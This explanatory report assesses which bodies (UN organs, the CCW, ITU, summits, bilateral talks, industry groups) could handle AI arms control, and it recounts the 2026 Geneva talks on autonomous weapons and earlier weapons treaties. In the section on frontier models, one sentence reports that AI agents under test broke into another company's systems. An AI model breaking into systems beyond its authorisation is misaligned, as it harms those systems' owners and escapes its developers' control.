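# Who should lead on AI arms control, verification and technical standards: the United Nations and its alternatives

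## What work has to be divided, and which bodies could do it?

Arms control means agreed limits on developing, holding or using weapons. States have applied it to landmines, chemical weapons and nuclear material. For more than a decade they have also argued about how to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces use to identify targets, sort intelligence and, in some weapons, choose what to attack. They disagree about what the limits should be and about who should set, check and enforce them. The United Nations is the obvious candidate, but treaty conferences, technical standards organisations, summits of willing governments, direct talks between the United States and China, and associations of AI companies all do some of this work or claim a role in it.

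For a while many people expected a single institution to govern AI. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an agency for very advanced AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for one body faded in less than a year because the problems were too varied, the actors too different and the rivalry between states too sharp. The paper predicts a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. If that is right, the useful question is which institution should do which work.

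### Six tasks

The Carnegie Endowment paper sorts the work into four functions: sharing scientific knowledge, promoting norms and standards, spreading the benefits of AI, and collective security. For arms control, spreading the benefits matters less, and collective security has to be divided further because a body that does one part of it well may be useless at another. These changes leave six tasks.

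Rule-makers have to decide what to forbid and what kind of promise to make. A legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol) creates obligations in international law for the states that join it. A political commitment is a public promise that creates no legal obligations, so governments can usually agree on it faster and can drop it without breaking the law. Negotiators sometimes postpone choosing between the two. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

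Technical standards turn a rule into something an engineer can test. For example, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, one CCW protocol prohibits anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find. The protocol's technical annex makes this testable by requiring each mine to return a signal equal to that of at least eight grams of iron. States have not agreed on any such figure for "human control" over a weapon.

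Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. It takes inspectors, instruments and a right of entry. The IAEA has these for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has them for chemicals, but the CCW has no inspectorate.

Assessing what the technology can do is a separate job from checking who is cheating. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a panel of 40 experts for scientific assessment. The United States and Paraguay voted against, the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News reported in *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The members serve for three years. Guterres said they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

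Handling incidents is a separate task, because an AI system can do serious damage without anyone breaking a rule. Governments then need a duty to report, a line of communication and people who can work out what happened. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for international reporting mechanisms for serious safety incidents, and China's ambassador called for emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

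Responding to violations is the most political of the six tasks. Someone has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach and whether to answer with criticism, sanctions or force. One reason to keep this task separate from the others is that a forum in which every member must agree can write a good technical standard but will struggle to declare a member in breach, since the accused state can object.

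### Three objects of control

The tasks also depend on what is being controlled. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its operator may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explains. Two drones with the same airframe can look identical from the ground, even if one sends video to a pilot who decides when to fire and the other attacks when its sensor readings match a stored target profile. Public information does not always establish how far a human took part in a particular attack. An examiner would need the software and the mission logs to tell the two drones apart. The examiner would also need to know international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, so AI specialists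 alone would miss some of them.

Military AI covers every use of AI by armed forces, including autonomous weapons. UN diplomats treat the other uses as a separate subject. A 2024 text in the Assembly's disarmament committee asked for states' views specifically on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations. Nuclear command is the clearest example of such an area. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that integrate AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and North Korea among the votes against. Experience with drone logs would help very little in checking such a promise, which would take people who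 understand early warning and launch procedures, and access to some of a state's most secret systems.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and private companies build most of them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a brief on the incident, the UN's scientific panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). An investigator of such a case needs machine-learning expertise and the internal records of both companies. A right to inspect military bases would not give access to those records, because no army holds them.

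The three objects overlap, because an army can run a frontier model inside an intelligence or targeting system. This overlap already affects the argument over which forum to use. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in October 2026 the United States said the UN was the wrong setting for debating "superintelligence in the military domain", a phrase that covers both frontier models and military AI.

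### What "the UN" means

Headlines such as ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) use "UN" for organs with very different powers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls the CCW's expert group a "United Nations body", though the group takes its mandate from the states that joined the CCW. There are five kinds of body to distinguish.

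Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss the principles governing disarmament and make recommendations, which states are free to ignore. The nuclear command resolution is still only a recommendation, although it uses the word "demand". The Assembly's decisions do take effect inside the organisation, where it approves the budget and can create new organs. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and most other questions need a simple majority.

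A vote in November 2026 shows how much the voting threshold can matter. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, passed a Russian text on civil AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). That is 58 per cent of the votes for and against, which is a majority but well short of two-thirds. The sponsors had expressly excluded military use. Resolutions on military AI have drawn far more support, including one that passed by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025, but Russia and the United States were among the five. Majority voting quickly records where most governments stand, but it does nothing to persuade the outvoted powers.

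The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Unlike the Assembly, it can make decisions that all UN members have agreed to carry out, under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter. It can investigate a dispute, determine that a threat to peace exists, impose sanctions and take military action. A decision on substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can block it by voting against. A permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, according to the United Nations' *Voting System*.

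A permanent member of the Security Council could break a rule on military AI and then veto the response. The Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can also veto the rule itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Council in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (Anews, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). While that remains American policy, the Council cannot adopt a binding limit on frontier models.

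The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff under the Secretary-General, prepares reports and runs meetings. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the Assembly authorised a three-day exchange among states on military AI for 2026 and left the summary to the disarmament office. The Secretary-General can publicly press governments to act but cannot order them to. Guterres wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but the CCW conference that November did not produce one.

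The UN's fifteen specialised agencies have their own members and founding treaties. The General Assembly may examine their administrative budgets but can only make recommendations. One of these agencies is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which was founded in 1865 and joined the UN system in 1949. It has 194 member states and, unusually, also admits companies as members. The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits through a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations, and publishes more than 300 technical standards a year. It is part of the UN system but is not an arms control body, because its constitution leaves states free to run their military radio installations as they choose.

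Treaty bodies are the easiest to mistake for the UN itself. The CCW's parties meet in Geneva with UN staff as their secretariat, but the parties make the decisions (UNODA, 2025). The CCW had 128 parties in March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The convention is a framework, and its prohibitions are in five protocols on matters such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any party may propose another protocol, but states join each one separately, so a new one would bind only the states that accepted it.

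The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state objects. In effect, each party has the blocking power that only five states have on the Security Council. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, from a disarmament group that campaigns for a different forum, says states have systematically used consensus as a veto. The usual defence is that consensus keeps militarily powerful states in the talks because they cannot be outvoted. UNODA's list of parties, which includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, gives this some support. Consensus can also produce agreement, as when the expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. However, the report left open the legal form of a future instrument, the hardest point to agree on.

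### Bodies outside the UN

Standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE, publish specifications for products, tests and management processes. The specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

Summits of willing states let governments act without waiting for states that object. The main series on military AI is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in 2023 and produces political commitments. PressAfrik reports that the next meeting will be in Nairobi in April 2027.

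Bilateral channels involve only the two governments whose consent is needed. Hürriyet Daily News reported that AI was on the agenda for the American and Chinese presidents in Washington in September 2026.

Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum bring together companies that build frontier models. Their members have technical staff and inside knowledge that most governments lack, but they have no authority over states or over companies that don't join.

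### How to compare them

Seven criteria help match these bodies to the six tasks. The most basic is whether the relevant states take part. Those are the nuclear powers for nuclear command, the United States and China for frontier models, and a much longer list of producers and users for autonomous weapons. Iran and North Korea were outside the CCW in UNODA's June 2024 list, so even a perfect CCW protocol would leave gaps. Two other criteria are the decision rule, which determines who can block an agreement, and legal force, which determines what a state is obliged to do once it has agreed.

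Technical staff and access to sites and information are separate criteria, because each is of little use without the other. Even excellent engineers cannot inspect a building they are not allowed to enter, and inspectors who are let in may not understand what they see if they have no training in machine learning.

Speed matters more for AI than it did for mines. The CCW's expert group has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 and will not recommend a legal form until 2028, by which time several generations of models will have been replaced. Funding can settle the choice of body before any other criterion does. Bjertén and Varella (2025) observed in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that the UN's cash shortage in 2025 forced delegations to weigh the expense of each resolution they tabled. The CCW parties' annual meeting that year shrank from three days to one and dealt mainly with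 administrative decisions, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

How much each criterion matters depends on the task. The UN's scientific panel can publish its findings even though the United States voted against the panel, but an inspectorate could not check any American laboratory if the United States refused to admit it.

The table compares the main intergovernmental forums that have taken up AI. The bodies with binding powers over military matters also let powerful states block a decision or stay outside it.

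| Body | Members | Decision rule | Legal force | Military use within remit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Simple majority; two-thirds for recommendations on peace and security | Recommendations to states | Yes |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, 5 of them permanent | Nine votes and no veto | Can bind all UN members | Yes, where it affects international peace and security |
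| ITU | 194 states, with companies and other organisations as non-state members | One vote per member state at its governing conferences | Radio Regulations binding; technical standards voluntary | No; states keep control of military radio |
| CCW | 128 states | Consensus | Each protocol binds the states that join it | Yes, for conventional weapons |
| REAIM summits | States that choose to attend | Each state decides whether to endorse the outcome | Political commitments | Yes, their main subject |
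| US–China talks | Two states | Both must agree | Political, unless the two conclude a treaty | Yes, if both agree to discuss it |

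## Can the UN's weapons convention produce rules on autonomous weapons?

A new CCW protocol needs every party's agreement. The parties meet once a year to discuss budgets and programmes of work, and usually take larger decisions at a Review Conference every five years. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella. Without inspectors, compliance with a protocol on autonomous weapons would depend on each state's own lawyers and commanders, unless the negotiators added stronger checks.

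### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of a treaty have one good precedent in the protocol on blinding lasers, which Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) mentions. The parties adopted it in October 1995, at the convention's first Review Conference, before such lasers were widely used. It bans states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. It does not cover blinding as a side effect of other military lasers.

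This narrow wording probably explains much of the success. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical sights, and gave up a device that few of them depended on and that had one gruesome purpose. The ban was also fairly simple to apply, because a weapon's design determined whether it was covered.

Autonomous weapons are harder to write rules for because armed forces want them for ordinary military work, and because the same drone may be lawful against a column of tanks in a desert but unlawful in a crowded town.

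The CCW's record since 1995 is poor. The laser protocol is still its most recent new protocol to ban a weapon outright. The parties added a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but it mainly deals with clearing unexploded munitions after the fighting. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the Guardian reported that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is slightly too harsh given the 2003 protocol.

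### From expert talks to an agreed text

Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 with informal meetings. The Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, and in 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Delegations still disagreed about what the talks should produce. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes proposals ranging from a legally binding instrument under the CCW to the view that states need no further legal measures.

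In 2023 the parties set this disagreement aside. They asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (UNODA, 2025). Governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted a list of good practices could both work under that mandate. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, gave them a single draft to edit, which delegates called the "rolling text". At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, he described thirty days of formal meetings over three years, with many informal consultations in between (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

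Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its membership, which would have been enough to open negotiations if the CCW decided by simple majority.

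Delegations at the group's final session received a revised draft on 3 September 2026, one day before the deadline, according to UNODA. On 4 September, the last day, the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing late, and told delegates to return at 7.30 in the evening. They adopted the report by consensus that night.

### What the experts agreed

The group first had to say what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The characterisation in the final report depends on the words "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, shortly before adoption in den Bosch read into the record an interpretation that a system's capability decides whether it falls within the characterisation,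 regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered tests based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

This is the opposite of the laser protocol's approach, in which the designer's purpose determines whether a weapon is covered. It closes a loophole, because a manufacturer could otherwise sell an autonomous drone as a piloted aircraft with an extra mode. It also covers many more weapons that armies value, which gives them more reason to resist strict rules.

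The characterisation leaves some weapons out. In den Bosch's reading, if officers planning an attack pick a particular enemy formation, that formation is a "specific group of targets", and a weapon they send against it can fall outside the characterisation. If the officers give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon determines which objects to attack, it falls inside. Ireland and Colombia treat the chair's interpretation as part of the agreed basis for later work. Türkiye recorded its view that the whole characterisation is only descriptive and does not prejudge later understandings.

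Negotiators had long discussed a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They disagree about how much of it survived in the report. The French delegate found clear prohibitions there, Brazil's said the group had diluted them, and Cuba's listed the two-tier approach among the report's omissions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law and attends the CCW as an observer, says the report mostly recalls existing general principles and rules, which helps explain the split. On that reading, an attack that would be indiscriminate if a human chose the targets is equally unlawful if a computer chooses them, but the report bans no new category of weapon.

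For systems that remain lawful, the report has measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life. People must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. It also has provisions on legal reviews and reducing bias, and states affirmed that responsibility for decisions cannot pass to a machine.

The passages on human involvement are the main political achievement. A year earlier, delegations were arguing over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". They settled on "control and human judgment" as a requirement for complying with international humanitarian law, and the American delegate called this a critical advance in collective thinking. But governments agree more on the wording than on its meaning. Italy's delegate said people may exercise the control directly or indirectly. Türkiye's said the requirement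 does not mean constant direct control in every phase of use, and that a system may act autonomously within mission parameters a human has already authorised. On that reading, an officer might meet the requirement by setting the area, time limit and type of target before launch. Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

Negotiators dropped several safeguards on the way to consensus. Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version of the rolling text had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability (being able to reconstruct how a system reached its decision), but that the final one did not. Ireland also regretted the absence of the role of ethical perspectives and of a duty to repeat the legal review after a system is modified. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that humans authorise major changes to a system's mission or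 targets. These last two omissions matter a great deal for software, because an update may change what a weapon attacks after lawyers have approved it.

In the United Nations transcript, delegates gave two explanations for the losses. The American delegate said the group had run out of time on how to review modified systems and on some other topics. Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations" for proposing changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. Both explanations can be true, since late amendments take up time. According to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a human check military targets identified by AI before a strike.

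Even the surviving text is not binding. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements without prejudging the outcome of future discussions. Türkiye went further, stating that "must" in the text only restates duties a given state already has.

### The Review Conference

Governments came to Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several plans for using the report. In October, a coalition of 50 states had proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). At the conference, the main advocates of finishing a binding treaty within a year were three Latin American countries (Brazil, Mexico and Panama), three European ones (Austria, Belgium and Ireland) and New Zealand. A slower plan, for a binding protocol by 2028, had clear majority support in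 the first days, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and his account of the closed-door sessions is the most detailed. The United States instead proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

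On the conference's first morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. Without agreement on that point, the parties could not adopt an agenda, and the formal meeting stopped before noon. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, moved the discussion into closed informal consultations. The dispute delayed the work and shut observers out of the discussion. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid public criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

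The dispute had other consequences. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of several states that are not parties to the convention, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that procedural disagreements had also kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing protocols, Anews reports. On Thursday, the Russian delegation asked to change passages of the draft report that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

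Meanwhile the text of the mandate grew weaker. The table follows the wording as Løvold recorded it.

| When | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or else "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
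| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, from about 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By 2 a.m., the treaty supporters had given up the guarantee of a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly told others he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The final mandate, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaves a binding protocol possible.

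Those involved judged this result differently. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Nakamitsu also called it a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI weapons, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

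The new mandate goes a little further than the one from 2023, because the group's task is now to write an instrument rather than formulate elements of one. But the parties have made no progress on whether the instrument will be binding. They have postponed that decision to 2028 and kept the rule that lets a single party block agreement.

### Why governments disagree

The Russian delegate said in September that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions as a precaution. He also claimed that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to prevent. The claim has some logic, since a more accurate weapon could kill fewer bystanders. But Russia did not accept any test of accuracy, and references to reliability and predictability, which bear directly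 on the claim, were dropped from the final report.

The United States also prefers existing law, with individual states setting their own controls, but its delegation took a more cooperative line. Diplomats at the November talks said that the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept while Russia obstructed in bad faith, according to Antena 3. In September the delegation had asked for a mandate of several years, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons. It argues that nobody can write a sound instrument until experts have worked out how existing rules apply to the technology. That argument does not justify taking five years after twelve years of talks. Bonnie Docherty, an arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, answered that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, RBC-Ukraine reports.

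Israel has given the least explanation of its position. Its delegate said in September that the CCW was the most appropriate forum and that the GGE report left open the nature of any agreement. In November, Israel joined the United States and Russia in resisting a timetable for a binding instrument, according to Bot Mutiny.

Türkiye objected in much more detail on the last day of the GGE. It does not want the group's work to become a step towards a legally binding instrument. It wanted the record to show that the report should not restrict legitimate research and industry or oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye is also not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war that many other governments take as their starting point. It does not want to acquire equivalent duties by another route.

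India's delegate asked for more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. He said states "inhabit different security realities" and argued that rules should not hold back legitimate research or peaceful uses. India also opposes a separate set of rules outside the CCW. It proposed that the group become a place where governments compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

China's position is unclear. Its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone, which commits China to very little. The Guardian listed China among the states willing to support a new protocol, while Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China has maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". These accounts can both be true, because China did not have to reveal how far it would go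 while Russia was blocking the text.

Reports on the larger European states also conflict. France and Germany appear in the 50-state coalition that asked for a negotiating mandate in October, but Antena 3's account of the conference lists them among the countries that opposed a new binding law, along with Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. France's statements suggest why. Its delegate said in September that France could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work towards one that everyone could join, and in November France promoted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. Observers could reasonably count that position as support for a binding law or opposition to it. Headline totals, which range from 50 states to more than 100, therefore mix firm supporters of a treaty with governments that would settle for less.

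The states that want a treaty mainly cite the need for legal certainty and the speed of technological change. Austria's delegate feared a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that would undermine the law. Mexico's delegate said the legal response had to keep up with fast-moving technology. Norway and Switzerland want binding rules too, but would accept an instrument that also contains guidelines. The Philippine delegate said autonomous weapons concern everyone and should not be left mainly to the great military powers.

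The ICRC has the most specific proposal. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target human beings. Among other limits, it would restrict the rest to attacking "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank or a missile launcher is military by nature. A house becomes a military objective only while fighters are using it, and a sensor may not detect that they have left. The proposal therefore keeps machines from making the judgements they are most likely to get wrong. It also forbids some of the uses that armies most want, such as attacking infantry, which is probably why it did not survive a process in which any government could veto it. In September the ICRC's delegate tried to persuade states that the old mandate was over and that only negotiations remained.

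### What consensus achieves and what it costs

The case for consensus is that it includes the states with significant capabilities. Singapore's delegate said in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if those states stayed out of it. Russia called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject, and the United States said the CCW had shown that it could deliver. Both accepted a text in which control and human judgement are necessary for lawful use, which a treaty drafted only by its supporters would not have got them to do.

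But states don't need a veto to protect themselves from obligations under the CCW. Russia could have let the majority negotiate a protocol and then declined to join it. The consensus rule also lets a state stop others from using the convention to bind themselves, which is much harder to defend as a way of keeping powerful states in the negotiations.

A defender of the consensus rule could answer that staying out of a treaty does not fully protect a state. If many states come to treat a treaty's rule as customary law, it may bind governments that never signed. A protocol can also make a weapon disreputable and so harder to buy, sell or use. The Turkish delegate stated that joining consensus on the GGE report did not mean accepting its formulations as customary law, and the Indian delegate objected to stigma. For these two governments the veto protects a real interest, but for the treaty's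 supporters, influence on states outside the treaty is one of the main reasons to have it.

The November conference strongly supports the complaint that one state can stop everyone. Russia alone held up the agenda on Monday, and it was the reported holdout when the word "negotiate" was dropped early on Saturday. But the United States also opposed a specific mandate for binding negotiations, according to the swissinfo report that Ziegler excerpts, and Türkiye had rejected any step towards a binding instrument. Because Russia objected first and longest, neither government had to decide whether to block a treaty on its own, and one of them might have done so if Russia had been persuaded.

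The CCW can therefore produce rules on autonomous weapons, but probably only rules that the leading military powers are already willing to accept. They were willing to give up blinding lasers in 1995, and in 2026 they accepted a shared description of autonomous weapons and a general requirement of human judgement. The most plausible result in 2028 is a document that restates existing law in more useful detail, perhaps with a few binding provisions and a larger set of guidelines. It would be of some use to military lawyers and to engineers who need to know what to build. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require Russia and the United States to change their minds within two years, and neither gave any sign of that in Geneva.

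Some governments had begun to question the investment in the talks before the conference met. Panama's delegate doubted that a group repeating the same discussions was worth its cost, and proposed limiting it to five days of meetings if the parties merely renewed the old mandate. She also suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call for a conference on a new protocol. South Africa wanted negotiations just as much but warned against moving them outside the CCW, because competing forums could deepen the divisions. After the result on 21 November, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to look elsewhere.

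## What happens when states leave a consensus forum?

At least four weapons treaties exist because governments stopped waiting for unanimity. Three ban anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017), and the fourth regulates the arms trade (2013). Their supporters reached them by two routes. The treaties' effect on states that stayed out has ranged from some restraint to no measurable change.

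### The two routes

A stand-alone process starts when one or a few governments invite others to a conference outside the blocked forum, with an aim and a deadline. States that accept the aim endorse a short declaration, and those that reject it stay away or attend as observers. A core group circulates a draft treaty and holds meetings in several countries over about a year. If participants at the final conference can't agree, a two-thirds majority can adopt the text. The treaty then opens for signature and enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it, or formally accepted its obligations. The UN Secretary-General usually keeps the official text and the list of members, even though the treaty was negotiated outside the UN.

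The other route is through the UN General Assembly. Sponsors submit a resolution to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes in October or November. The full Assembly then votes, usually in December. The resolution can set the dates and rules of a negotiating conference open to every member state. Sponsors have to watch those rules, because a majority can vote for a conference that itself decides by consensus, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty.

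Article 8 of the CCW also offers a little-noticed way out of the forum, which Panama mentioned in September. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains the procedure. A party sends the Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol, and he asks all the parties for their views. If 65 or more agree, he convenes a conference, which states outside the convention may also attend. Sixty-six parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text, one more than the number required. But Article 8 does not clearly say how the conference would take decisions. It refers to agreement with the "full participation" of the states present, which opponents of a protocol would probably read as consensus.

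### Landmines and cluster munitions

In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada hosted about 50 sympathetic governments in Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first drafts. When negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 to finish the text, the United States asked for several changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. A consensus rule would have let the United States block the treaty, but the Oslo talks had no such rule, so the other governments could refuse the changes and go ahead without it. In December, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, and the United States stayed out.

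Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. After the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations, 46 states met in Oslo in February 2007 and promised a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin.

The willing states still bargained hard among themselves. America's allies secured a clause that lets members take part in joint operations with countries that use cluster munitions. The treaty also exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy and deactivate itself. Negotiators exempted these weapons, which find their own targets, from a humanitarian ban because they leave fewer duds that could injure civilians.

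Both treaties led their members to destroy large stockpiles of weapons. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. In 2023, parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions finished destroying their declared stocks of about 1.5 million weapons, which contained 179 million submunitions.

The effect on casualties is harder to isolate. Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by researchers linked to the campaign for the treaty, counts people killed or injured by mines, including improvised ones, and by other leftover explosives. It recorded more than 9,000 casualties in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. Several wars ended during the years of decline, and new ones in Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar account for much of the later rise.

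Some non-members changed their behaviour too. The United States has not produced anti-personnel mines since 1997, although it had stopped exporting them five years earlier, before there was a treaty. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, ended production in 2016 after political resistance to foreign sales. India abstains on the Assembly's annual resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty, but its delegate said in 2023 that it observes a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. He also said that India had stopped making undetectable mines, and he credited that step to the protocol of the CCW, the forum that the treaty's supporters had bypassed.

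The restraint has not held in a major war. Russia has laid mines and fired cluster munitions across Ukraine since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. A state at war cannot complete a withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty, so Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. Other members dispute whether the suspension is legal.

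All five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty border Russia, which never joined it. The treaty still has about 160 members, but the departures suggest that a ban that binds only the states that choose to join is weakest where a member expects to fight a non-member and thinks the banned weapon would help.

### The arms trade and nuclear weapons

The Arms Trade Treaty requires members to assess the risk that weapons they export will contribute to serious abuses, and to refuse some sales. The UN General Assembly had asked that the treaty be negotiated by consensus, largely to keep the United States involved. A first conference failed in July 2012, when the American delegation asked for more time. At the second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Five days later, the sponsors took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23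 abstentions.

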